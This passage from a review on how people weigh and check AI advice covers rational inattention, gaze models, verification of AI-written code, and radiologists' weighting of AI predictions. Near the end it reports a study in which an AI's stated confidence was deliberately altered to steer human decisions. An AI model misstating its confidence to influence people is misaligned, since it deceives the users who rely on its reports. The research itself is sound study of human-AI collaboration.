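A check costs $\kappa$ times the amount by which it is expected to reduce this entropy. If a reviewer thinks an output is equally likely to be right or wrong, the entropy is 0.69. Becoming 90% sure either way reduces it to 0.33 and costs 0.37$\kappa$, while becoming certain reduces it to zero and costs 0.69$\kappa$. Going from 90% sure to certain therefore costs nearly as much as getting to 90%, so a rational reviewer often stops before she is certain. She also chooses what to learn, and looks for the information that matters most to her decision.

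*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies the theory to people who receive a machine's prediction before they check for themselves, using a model with two possible states and two possible actions. According to a summary in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026), the prediction improves accuracy but can increase some errors and make people work harder.

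### How correct advice can stop a useful check

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, asked whether the improvement survives in more complicated problems. They judge the quality of the final decision and leave out the cost of reaching it, since a patient cares whether the treatment was right and not how hard the doctor worked. Let $G(\mu)$ be the average quality of the decision when someone with beliefs $\mu$ does whatever checking she finds worthwhile. Advice moves her from her starting beliefs $\mu_0$ to new beliefs $\mu_y$, with probability $\alpha_y$ for each possible message $y$. It lowers the quality of decisions when

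$$\sum_y \alpha_y\,G(\mu_y) < G(\mu_0).$$

This cannot happen if $G$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With two states, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", beliefs reduce to a single probability, and Chen and colleagues prove that $G$ is always convex. Advice therefore never lowers average quality, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. The result assumes that the person gives the advice exactly the weight it deserves. It also concerns only average quality, so an AI could improve decisions overall while readers caught fewer of the cancers that it missed, as in the Nottingham mammography experiment.

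The guarantee fails with three states. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the condition is severe, 1 if it is mild, and −3 if the patient has a third condition that makes treatment harmful. Withholding treatment is worth 0. Before any tests, the doctor's probabilities are 0.1 for severe, 0.3 for mild and 0.6 for the third condition. The price of information $\kappa$ is 1.

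When the default is to do nothing, checking is worthwhile only if

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,e^{u(x)} > 1,$$

where $u(x)$ is the value of treatment in state $x$. At the start, the sum is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 20.09 = 2.85, so the doctor investigates.

Now suppose an AI tells her, always correctly, whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats at once. If it is not, she assigns a probability of one-third to the mild condition and two-thirds to the third condition, and the sum drops to 0.94. She stops investigating and treats nobody in this group. The payoffs for 1,000 patients give the following results.

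| Condition | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Benefit without AI | Benefit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 133 | 0 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | 9 | 0 | −26 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 | 257 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 228 | 100 | 364 | 300 |

The AI finds the 14 severe cases that the doctor would have missed and spares nine patients a harmful treatment, but 133 patients with the mild condition go untreated. Without the AI, the doctor investigated because a case might be severe, and this also identified many of the mild cases. Once the AI finds the severe cases, the benefit of treating the mild condition is too small to justify the effort of investigating. This is not over-reliance in the usual sense, because the advice is never wrong.

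The doctor is better off, because her investigations had taken time worth 244 units per 1,000 patients, and the AI saves all of that for a loss of 64 units of benefit. A hospital that valued her time at the same rate would welcome the change, but the patients with the mild condition would not.

Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. In the example, the benefit is 364 with no advice and 300 with advice about severity, and it would be 600 with advice that identified all three conditions.

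They also describe a subtler harm, in which advice diverts attention instead of stopping a check. In their example, a clerk sorts cases into four categories. A correct answer is worth 30 in three of them and 5 in the fourth, which is routine. Advice that a case is probably routine draws some of the clerk's attention to the routine category and away from the others. The loss is only about 0.6%, and they prove that this harm cannot occur if every category is worth the same. None of these results comes from observing people, but they suggest that an employer should record which follow-up tests and searches people stop doing after an AI is introduced, as well as their final decisions.

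### Where people look

Engineers who study pilots, drivers and plant operators have usually modelled attention as the direction of a person's gaze. The subject goes back to studies of pilots' eye movements during instrument landings. They inspired John Senders to record how people watched a bank of dials with randomly moving pointers, according to *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*. The best-known later model is SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed it for pilots, and Wang and Pinto note that others have extended it to drivers. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones, gives it as

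$$P = s\,S - ef\,EF + ex\,EX + v\,V.$$

The capital letters describe an area of the scene, and the small letters are weights. Salience $S$ is how strongly the area catches the eye, and effort $EF$ is how hard it is to look there, for example because the head must turn. Expectancy $EX$ is how often something changes there, and value $V$ is how much the information matters to the task. The resulting scores must be rescaled across all the areas to give each area's share of looking time.

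A version of the SEEV model that keeps only expectancy and value serves as a standard for how an expert should divide visual attention. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 61 anaesthetists who wore eye-trackers while they put a simulated patient to sleep. Three experts rated the expectancy and value of four groups of viewing areas in each of five phases of the procedure. The predicted shares of looking time correlated at 0.78 with the observed shares.

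However, looking in the right places only weakly predicted noticing changes. While the anaesthetists inserted the breathing tube, they looked at the patient for more than 90% of the time and at the monitoring equipment for less than 1%. The patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 of the 61 noticed. Those whose gaze during this phase fitted the model better noticed more of the clinically important events, but the correlation was only 0.26. Some changes could also be heard, which a gaze model does not account for.

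SEEV takes value as an input, whereas an economic model derives the value of a look from the decision that depends on it. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) connects the two approaches. Its simulated driver divides its gaze between the road and a search task on a screen in the car. While it looks at the screen, its estimate of the car's position grows less certain, and it looks back at the road when the expected loss from this uncertainty outweighs the progress on the search. The driver learned when to look through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes over many trials, instead of following prewritten rules.

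The model predicts shorter glances at the screen on curves than on straight roads, and longer ones when a lane-centring system keeps the car in position. It represents trust in that system as a greater tolerance for uncertainty, which the simulated driver has learned. Jokinen and colleagues checked the predicted glance lengths against a laboratory data set and recordings of people driving on real roads.

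| Model | What it predicts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effort-cost condition | Whether a person accepts a suggestion | Accuracy of the person and the machine, payoffs, cost of effort |
| Rational inattention | What a person learns before deciding, and the errors that remain | Starting beliefs, payoffs in every state, price of information |
| SEEV | Share of looking time for each area | A list of areas, expert ratings, eye-tracking to test the fit |
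| Optimal supervisory control | When a person looks away and looks back | A simulated task, rewards, recorded glances |

The cost of effort and the price of information are the hardest entries to measure, because nobody can observe them directly. Gaze is easier to record, but SEEV's ratings leave room for judgement. *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* notes that the results of such models vary widely with the factors and calculations researchers choose. A gaze record also cannot show whether a radiologist who looked at a suggestion for two seconds was testing it or only reading it.

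### Does cheaper checking reduce over-reliance?

If people over-rely on AI partly because checking takes effort, making checks easier should reduce over-reliance. Early experiments mostly found that having the AI explain its answers did not help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that checking the explanations in those experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes roughly as long as reading the passage.

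Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In small mazes the highlighting made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted, because the mazes were easy to solve. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance. They had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

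Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than a bare suggestion. When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. In another study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents rather than one cent.

These are good tests of the cost-benefit idea, but the maze made checking unusually reliable. Anyone who traced the path would see the wall, and the AI's errors always showed up in its explanation. A language model can give a fluent and consistent argument for a wrong answer, and a low-effort check of that argument won't reveal the error.

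Later work supports the theory's claim about incentives more firmly than its claim about easier checking. The bonuses in the Holstein experiment sharply reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions, because people may then not investigate further. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a simulation in which easier verification did not reduce the harm from over-reliance, because users still copied the unverified use they saw around them. When verification was made visible to others, nearly all users verified. The simulated users followed social rules written by the modellers, so the result holds only to the extent that real colleagues copy one another in the same way.

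### Checks that could not find the fault

Cost-benefit models usually assume that the effort of checking gives a person some chance of finding the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people's checks achieved. In their laboratory study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used an AI agent to write six short programs. Two of each person's programs contained a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions.

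In one task, a program meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a recorded outcome.

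| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Program contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| Person checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 54% |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Person fixed it this way | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects by other means, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. In 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and in five they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem. People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether the defect was fixed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it survived, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

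The detection rate $d$ from the example of Maria and Tom is here the product of the shares of people who chose a check that could expose the defect (0.54), then understood the result (0.86), and then fixed the program (0.87), which gives 0.40. If people had made extra checks in all 71 tasks, and the later shares had stayed the same, they would have fixed about 28 defects this way instead of 26. If every extra check had been able to expose the defect, they would have fixed about 48. The figure of 48 is probably too high, because people who think of the right test are likely to be better at reading its result. Even so, most of the loss came from choosing checks that could not expose the defect, and little came from not checking at all.

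A model in which more effort always means more detection would misrepresent these participants, since nearly all of them made some effort. In rational inattention theory, a check that reveals nothing takes no attention and leaves beliefs unchanged, so a person who had run only uninformative checks would remain as unsure as before. The participants felt confident after such checks. The theory also assumes that people know which information is worth attending to, and many of the participants lacked that knowledge. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

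Some evidence still supports the effort models. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though the longer time includes the repair. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, which suggests they were reading or thinking. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort, as the effort-cost condition would predict.

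Dissanayake and colleagues held preliminary interviews with 12 other people. Some said they knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only after an error that they had stopped paying attention. A cost-benefit model describes the deliberate cases well, but it describes the others only if people can weigh costs unconsciously, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) regard over-reliance as typically unintended, even when it stems from limited time and mental capacity.

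Practice seemed to improve the choice of checks more than their number. Participants saw their results after three programs, and then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first. The share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92%, while the share with a check that exposed the defect rose from 42% to 57%. That rise could be due to chance. The gains may also be specific to these tasks, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one program to 75% on another.

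Logs from real work could capture this difference if they recorded what each check covered. For the billing program, the inputs to a reviewer's tests would show whether any test included a refund. The number of tests, or the minutes spent on them, would reveal little about the chance of catching the fault.

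## Cognitive bias as a distortion in weighing evidence

A reviewer who has chosen a useful test and read its result correctly still has to decide how to weigh that result against the machine's advice. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from some standard for weighing evidence. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief. An answer that is biased by one standard can be correct by another.

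### A weight for each kind of evidence

Suppose that half of the scans in a set show a tumour. For one scan, a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of a tumour from her own reading, and the AI estimates 90%. The odds of a tumour are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is not, so her odds are 1.5 and the AI's are 9. If the two estimates are independent among scans with a tumour and among scans without one, the combined odds under Bayes' rule are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or a chance of about 93%.

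Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each part of the sum can then have its own weight. The economist David Grether used weights of this kind in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule. If $p_H$ is the person's own estimate, $p_M$ the machine's and $p$ the final one, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_H\log\frac{p_H}{1-p_H} + w_M\log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}.$$

An ideal reasoner gives both a weight of 1 when the evidence is independent. If the radiologist gives the AI half weight, its odds of 9 count as 3 (the square root of 9), and her final odds are 4.5, a probability of about 82%. The last column of the table shows a second scan, where she thinks a tumour is unlikely and the AI's output suggests otherwise.

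| Pattern | $w_H$ | $w_M$ | Own 60%, AI 90% | Own 20%, AI 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, independent evidence | 1 | 1 | 93% | 43% |
| Neglect of the AI | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 30% |
| Automation bias | 1 | 2 | 99% | 69% |
| Anchoring on the AI's figure | 0.5 | 1 | 92% | 60% |

Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure one sees. If the radiologist sees the AI's figure first, she gives her own evidence too little weight, as in the last row. If she makes her own estimate first and then hardly changes it, the weights look like those in the second row. The weights alone therefore do not show whether she is anchored on her own estimate or distrusts the AI.

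Giving the AI half weight is also not always a bias. If only three in four of the scans that the AI rates at 90% show a tumour, its rating should count as odds of 3 to 1, and the radiologist who ends at 82% is right. Likewise, if she is right only three times in four when she says 90%, she should give her own log-odds half weight.

Following wrong advice does not prove bias. A radiologist who thinks the chance of a tumour is 30%, and then sees a 95% estimate from an AI with a good record, should raise her own estimate to 89%. If there is no tumour, an ideal reasoner would have made the same error. Judging whether she gives advice too much weight requires comparing her answers with the ideal reasoner's over many cases.

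### When the person and the machine use the same evidence

In practice, the radiologist and the AI usually look at the same scan. If a faint shadow raised her estimate, it probably raised the AI's too, and multiplying the odds counts the shadow twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect. To avoid it, she has to ask what the AI's prediction adds to what she has already seen. Let $y$ be 1 if there is a tumour and 0 if there is not, $h$ what she has seen and $m$ the AI's prediction. The Bayesian answer is then

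$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_H}{1-p_H} + \log\frac{P(m\mid y{=}1)}{P(m\mid y{=}0)} + \left[\log\frac{P(m\mid y{=}1,h)}{P(m\mid y{=}0,h)} - \log\frac{P(m\mid y{=}1)}{P(m\mid y{=}0)}\right].$$

The first two terms are the earlier sum with full weights. The term in square brackets corrects for overlap and is zero when the evidence is independent. A person with correlation neglect leaves out this correction.

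Changing the weight on the AI cannot replace this term. In the extreme case, the AI has used everything the radiologist saw and more, so its figure is the right answer. When her estimate is 60% and the AI's is 90%, a weight of about 0.8 on the AI gives the correct 90%. When hers is 80% and the AI's is 60%, the weight would have to be about −2.4. If she ignores the overlap here, she treats the AI's 60% as mild support and moves up to 86% instead of down to 60%.

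### Extra time as a remedy for anchoring

Early work applied these ideas to people who defer too much to AI. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives separate weights to the data in front of a person, the AI's output and the person's prior belief. It models anchoring as a weight above 1 on the AI's output, and confirmation bias as a weight above 1 on the prior belief. A negative weight on the AI's output represents the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for one answer pushes people towards the other.

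They measured how often people agreed with the AI and tested whether extra time would reduce that agreement, but did not estimate these weights. The idea of anchoring goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who proposed in 1974 that people start from an anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Later researchers explained the shortfall as a sensible way to save time and effort, a consideration that also applied to checking in the previous section.

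In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about each student. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They reversed the AI's correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. Nobody did the task without the AI at each time limit, so part of the increase may reflect having more time to read the ten facts.

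The second experiment, with 479 people, gave some groups 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without the AI. The groups did differ in cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
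|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether confidence was low or high | 43.8% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect here. Adding the AI's confidence helped, but every group that saw it also had the change in timing, so their effects cannot be fully separated. Even the best assisted group was 18 percentage points less accurate on these cases than people who worked without the AI. The group that got extra time without an explanation also agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

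### Weights estimated from radiologists

Later experiments that estimated the weights found that people on average gave the AI too little weight. The most detailed is reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first released in 2023. Yu, Moehring and colleagues used its X-ray data to look for predictors of who benefits from AI.

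In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

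The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain.

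To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI. They got this from 68 of the radiologists, 33 of whom read each case four times in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 of whom read each case first without the AI and then with it. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how much evidence each AI prediction actually carried, so that radiologists who discounted an overconfident AI would not appear to neglect its evidence.

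The best-fitting model gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own evidence a weight of 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist who estimates 60% and sees an AI estimate of 90% ends at about 72%, instead of the 93% that weights of 1 would give. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, meaning less weight on the AI than on one's own evidence, and use automation bias for the reverse.

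The second error was correlation neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. Two models that allowed for overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologists' own fitted the data far worse than a model in which radiologists treated the two as independent. The estimated weight on the AI was 0.53 in the model that fully allowed for overlap, about twice as high as in the independence model but still well below 1. In a November 2025 revision, they used a different machine-learning method and found the same two errors.

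A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes her decision, it improves it. Correlation neglect can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, she puts the chance at 40% after seeing the X-ray, and the AI, having used everything she saw, estimates 30%. She should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, it seems to support the condition, and with the estimated weights, she goes up to about 50%.

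Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what the model predicted the AI would do to someone who ignored the overlap.

| Expected effect of the AI's prediction | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves her the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

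A minus sign means the AI improved the estimates. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which explains how radiologists could move towards a more accurate AI without becoming more accurate.

These errors affect who should decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the cheapest arrangement for diagnosing one condition, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost becomes very large, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, but in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence ideally, showing them the prediction would be better far more often.

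The calculation treats each condition separately, and it assumes that radiologists would behave the same way once they knew the AI had taken some cases. It is also based on the average radiologist, although the weights varied between individuals and 48% of radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Better training might change the weights.

The low weight on the AI can be consistent with the mammography experiments, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced readers. Even at a low weight, a confident AI prediction can change the conclusion of an unsure radiologist. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who puts the chance at 30% and sees the AI's estimate of 95% ends at just over 50%. The readers in the Dratsch experiment also saw a suggested category, not a probability, and did not first record their own opinion.

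Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data of all 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, radiologists whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with the AI. This makes sense, because a person needs to know how good her own evidence is to weigh it against the machine's. Less accurate radiologists also improved more, once Martin controlled for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The differences were small, at 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference in each trait. Neither was statistically reliable in a subset of 140 radiologists that approximates the sample Yu, Moehring and colleagues used.

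### Where the weighted sum fits badly

The same formula does less well on a simpler task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. People were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it.

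The weighted sum had weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for people's own estimates, which is again neglect of the AI. But people left their estimate unchanged in 79% of cases, and they moved furthest when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly. When they had put the chance of being over 21 at 10% or less (2.5% on average) and the AI answered "Over 21", they raised their estimate to 32% on average. The fitted formula predicts a rise from 2.5% to only about 10%, because a log-odds sum changes extreme probabilities very little.

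A simpler rule with one parameter fitted better than the weighted sum, capturing 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers compared with 42%. Under this rule, people whose estimate already agrees with the recommendation keep it, and the others move 56% of the way towards 50%, for example from 2.5% to 29%. The weighted sum still described about a third of individuals better than a similar rule with a personal threshold.

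Kovach and colleagues also show how much the label "bias" depends on assumptions. Only half of the participants learned how often the AI was right for people over and under 21, and even they could not work out a single Bayesian answer, because they did not know how far the AI's evidence overlapped with what they saw in the photograph. Without limits on what participants might believe about this overlap, any change from one estimate to another can count as Bayesian, as long as neither is exactly 0 or 100%. Calling the behaviour neglect therefore requires an assumption about the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues likewise leave open whether their radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of the AI.

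### Biases that depend on order

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that Bayesian updating should not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. This gives another test for bias. Suppose a new user starts by thinking an AI is as likely to be right as wrong, then sees it get five cases right and five wrong. A Bayesian treats the starting belief as a few cases already seen, adds the new cases and ends at 50%, whether the right or the wrong ones came first.

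| How the user learns | Five right, then five wrong | Five wrong, then five right |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every case equally | 50% | 50% |
| Gives half weight to cases that contradict her current view | 63% | 37% |
| Moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result each time | 27% | 73% |

The first two rows use a starting belief equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. The AI's early success sways the user in the second row, and the latest cases sway the user in the third. An order effect is a bias only if the AI stays the same. If it receives updates, recent results deserve more weight.

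The experiments so far provide little evidence of how strong these effects are with AI. In the Dratsch experiment, the first ten suggestions were always right, which may have built trust, but there was no comparison group that saw errors early on. Participants in the first Rastogi experiment had learned that the AI was 85% accurate and then saw test predictions that were right only 58% of the time. Kovach and colleagues tested how people reacted to advice that must have seemed wrong to them. People moved slightly less on the next photograph, but the effect almost disappeared once the analysis controlled for other factors. Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order of conditions and found no effect of order on accuracy.

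The previous case can also affect the next one directly. For example, a radiologist who has just found a tumour may be quicker to suspect another. A model can represent this by adding a term for the previous answer to the weighted sum. The term should be zero if the cases are unrelated, but scans in a real list may be related because staff may put suspicious ones together, as they seem to have done in the Norwegian screening programme. A test for this bias therefore needs cases in random order.

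Reliance can change considerably over longer periods. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the scans the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. As with the GitHub reviewers, the rate alone does not show why. The change suggests that a weight estimated when a tool is new may be out of date a year later.

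### Assuming a bias or learning it

Two approaches to modelling a biased person fail in different ways. One is to assume a form for the bias, such as the weighted sum, and estimate a few parameters from data. The other is to learn the bias from behaviour with a flexible method, as Shah and colleagues did with a neural network.

| | Assuming the form of the bias | Learning the bias from behaviour |
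|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A formula, and enough cases to estimate a few weights | Many cases, and either known goals on some tasks or people who are close to rational |
| What it gives | Weights that a manager can interpret and compare | A prediction of behaviour, often without a clear reason |
| Where it fails | When people do not follow the formula | When data are few, or people behave differently on new tasks |

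Inferring bias from behaviour requires extra assumptions, because behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors. Learning how people weigh advice is easier than learning how they plan, because an experimenter can pay participants for accuracy, which largely fixes their goal, and can ask for an estimate before showing them the advice. The experimenter can then compare the first estimate and the advice with the final estimate. Workplace records usually lack the first estimate, so a person's agreement with the AI does not show how much weight they gave its advice.

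In the photograph experiment, the rule with one parameter predicted new cases better than the weighted sum with three, so choosing a suitable formula mattered more than flexibility. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposed a model that first predicts whether advice changes a person's answer at all, and then by how much. Such a model would suit the many people in the photograph experiment who kept their first answer.

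*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) used a fitted model of this kind to change how confident the AI appeared. In simulations where people behaved as the fitted model predicted, the altered advice improved their final accuracy, and they responded to it more often. These gains depend on real people continuing to behave that way. If people noticed that the AI overstated its confidence, they would have good reason to give its advice less weight.

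Some features of these models carry over to other people and tasks. The 2021 paper reports that its two-stage model also held in other countries, under other study conditions and among experts on a skin-disease task. Neglect of the AI appeared among both radiologists and online participants. The AI's weight relative to people's own evidence was less consistent, at about 0.3 among the radiologists and 0.65 among the participants who judged faces. The tasks, the people and the form of advice all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

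Differences between individuals are just as large. In the hospital study, some radiologists rejected half of the scans that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. In the photograph experiment, 8.5% of participants never changed an estimate. Participants moved further towards the AI if they believed it was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in their own judgement. An average weight would therefore describe any one person poorly, and a system that overstated its confidence to correct for average neglect would mislead people who already deferred too much. To estimate a person's own weights, the system needs their unaided answers to some of the cases, and occasional new ones as their reliance changes.

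## Tracking several states from actions, questions and sensors

Collecting unaided answers takes working time, and the answers mainly show how a person weighs advice. To notice during a shift that a radiologist is overloaded or has stopped trusting its suggestions, a system needs more frequent evidence. It can use what she does, what she says when asked, and what sensors record from her body or equipment. All of these also change for reasons unrelated to the state being tracked.

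### What the signals respond to

| Signal | What researchers infer from it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or overriding advice | Trust | Cost of a mistake, effort of checking |
| Response time | Workload | Stakes, interruptions, an unfamiliar screen |
| Self-report | Any state | Wording, mood, the wish to look competent |
| Gaze | Attention | Layout of the display |
| Pupil size | Workload | Light |
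| Heart rate, skin conductance | Stress, effort | Movement, heat, caffeine |
| EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | Sleepiness, workload | Muscle movement, electrical interference |
| Steering and braking | Sleepiness, distraction | Road shape, traffic, driving style |

Overrides and response times are the easiest signals to collect, because the software can log them anyway. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) inferred trust from overrides and workload from response times. In their online experiment, people searched 45 buildings for gunmen while a robot, right 70% of the time, recommended light or heavy armour. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus another 20 if gunmen were present. A search in heavy armour always took 7. In the fitted model, a recommendation of heavy armour left people in a state of high trust more than 91%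 of the time. People may have complied because wrongly following that recommendation wasted only four seconds. They were also more likely to be in the slow-responding state, labelled high workload, when the robot recommended light armour. Akash and colleagues suggest that people were considering the riskier choice more carefully, so a slow response can be a sign of care as well as of overload.

Asking people is more direct, but it interrupts them and their answers are unsteady. In *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged whether photographs of faces were real. They then saw the verdict of a supposed AI, which was preset to agree with them about 75% of the time. After every 28 photographs, they rated its reliability from 0 to 100, and some people's ratings rose and fell sharply from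 one block to the next. The researchers modelled trust as having no definite value until somebody asks about it, an assumption they call debatable. Every participant was asked for ratings, so the experiment could not show whether asking changes trust. The swings may instead come from people using the 100-point scale inconsistently.

Cameras and eye-trackers do not interrupt people, but what they record depends heavily on the task. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) filmed 72 people with a webcam while they did four tasks at once at three levels of difficulty. As the load rose, people's eyes narrowed, their mouths moved more and their gaze shifted downwards. The researchers attribute the mouth movements largely to the communications task and the downward gaze to looking at the keyboard, so a detector trained on such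 recordings may partly be recognising which task a person is doing. Task performance was an even less dependable guide to load, because accuracy at tracking a target fell as the difficulty rose, while accuracy at the communications task improved.

Measuring heart rate and skin conductance usually requires a device that touches the skin, and a radiologist's pulse rises when she climbs the stairs as well as when she is under pressure. Sale and colleagues note that EEG is particularly vulnerable to electrical interference and muscle activity outside a laboratory. Combining signals helps somewhat. In *REVELIO* (2025), which estimated task load from heart, skin and eye measurements, the combination beat the best single signal in 11 of 12 main comparisons, but only four of the differences were statistically significant. In a memory test and in video games, pupil size alone did as well as all the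 signals combined. But a radiologist's pupils also react to the brightness of each scan, which can't be held constant in a reading room as it can in a laboratory.

### Detectors on people they have not seen

An employer would want a detector that works on new staff from their first day, but many published accuracy figures do not measure this. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers cut everyone's recordings into short pieces and divide the pieces at random between training and testing. The detector is then tested on the same people it was trained on, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on anyone else. A proper test uses people whose data were left out of training entirely.

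| Signal and task | People | Accuracy on people in the training data | Accuracy on new people | Guessing among equally common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam, three levels of workload (Sale) | 72 | 85% | 43% | 33% |
| EEG, three levels of driver fatigue (Yip) | 23 | 82% | 56% | 33% |
| EEG, alert or drowsy driver (Yip) | 11 | 97% | 83% | 50% |

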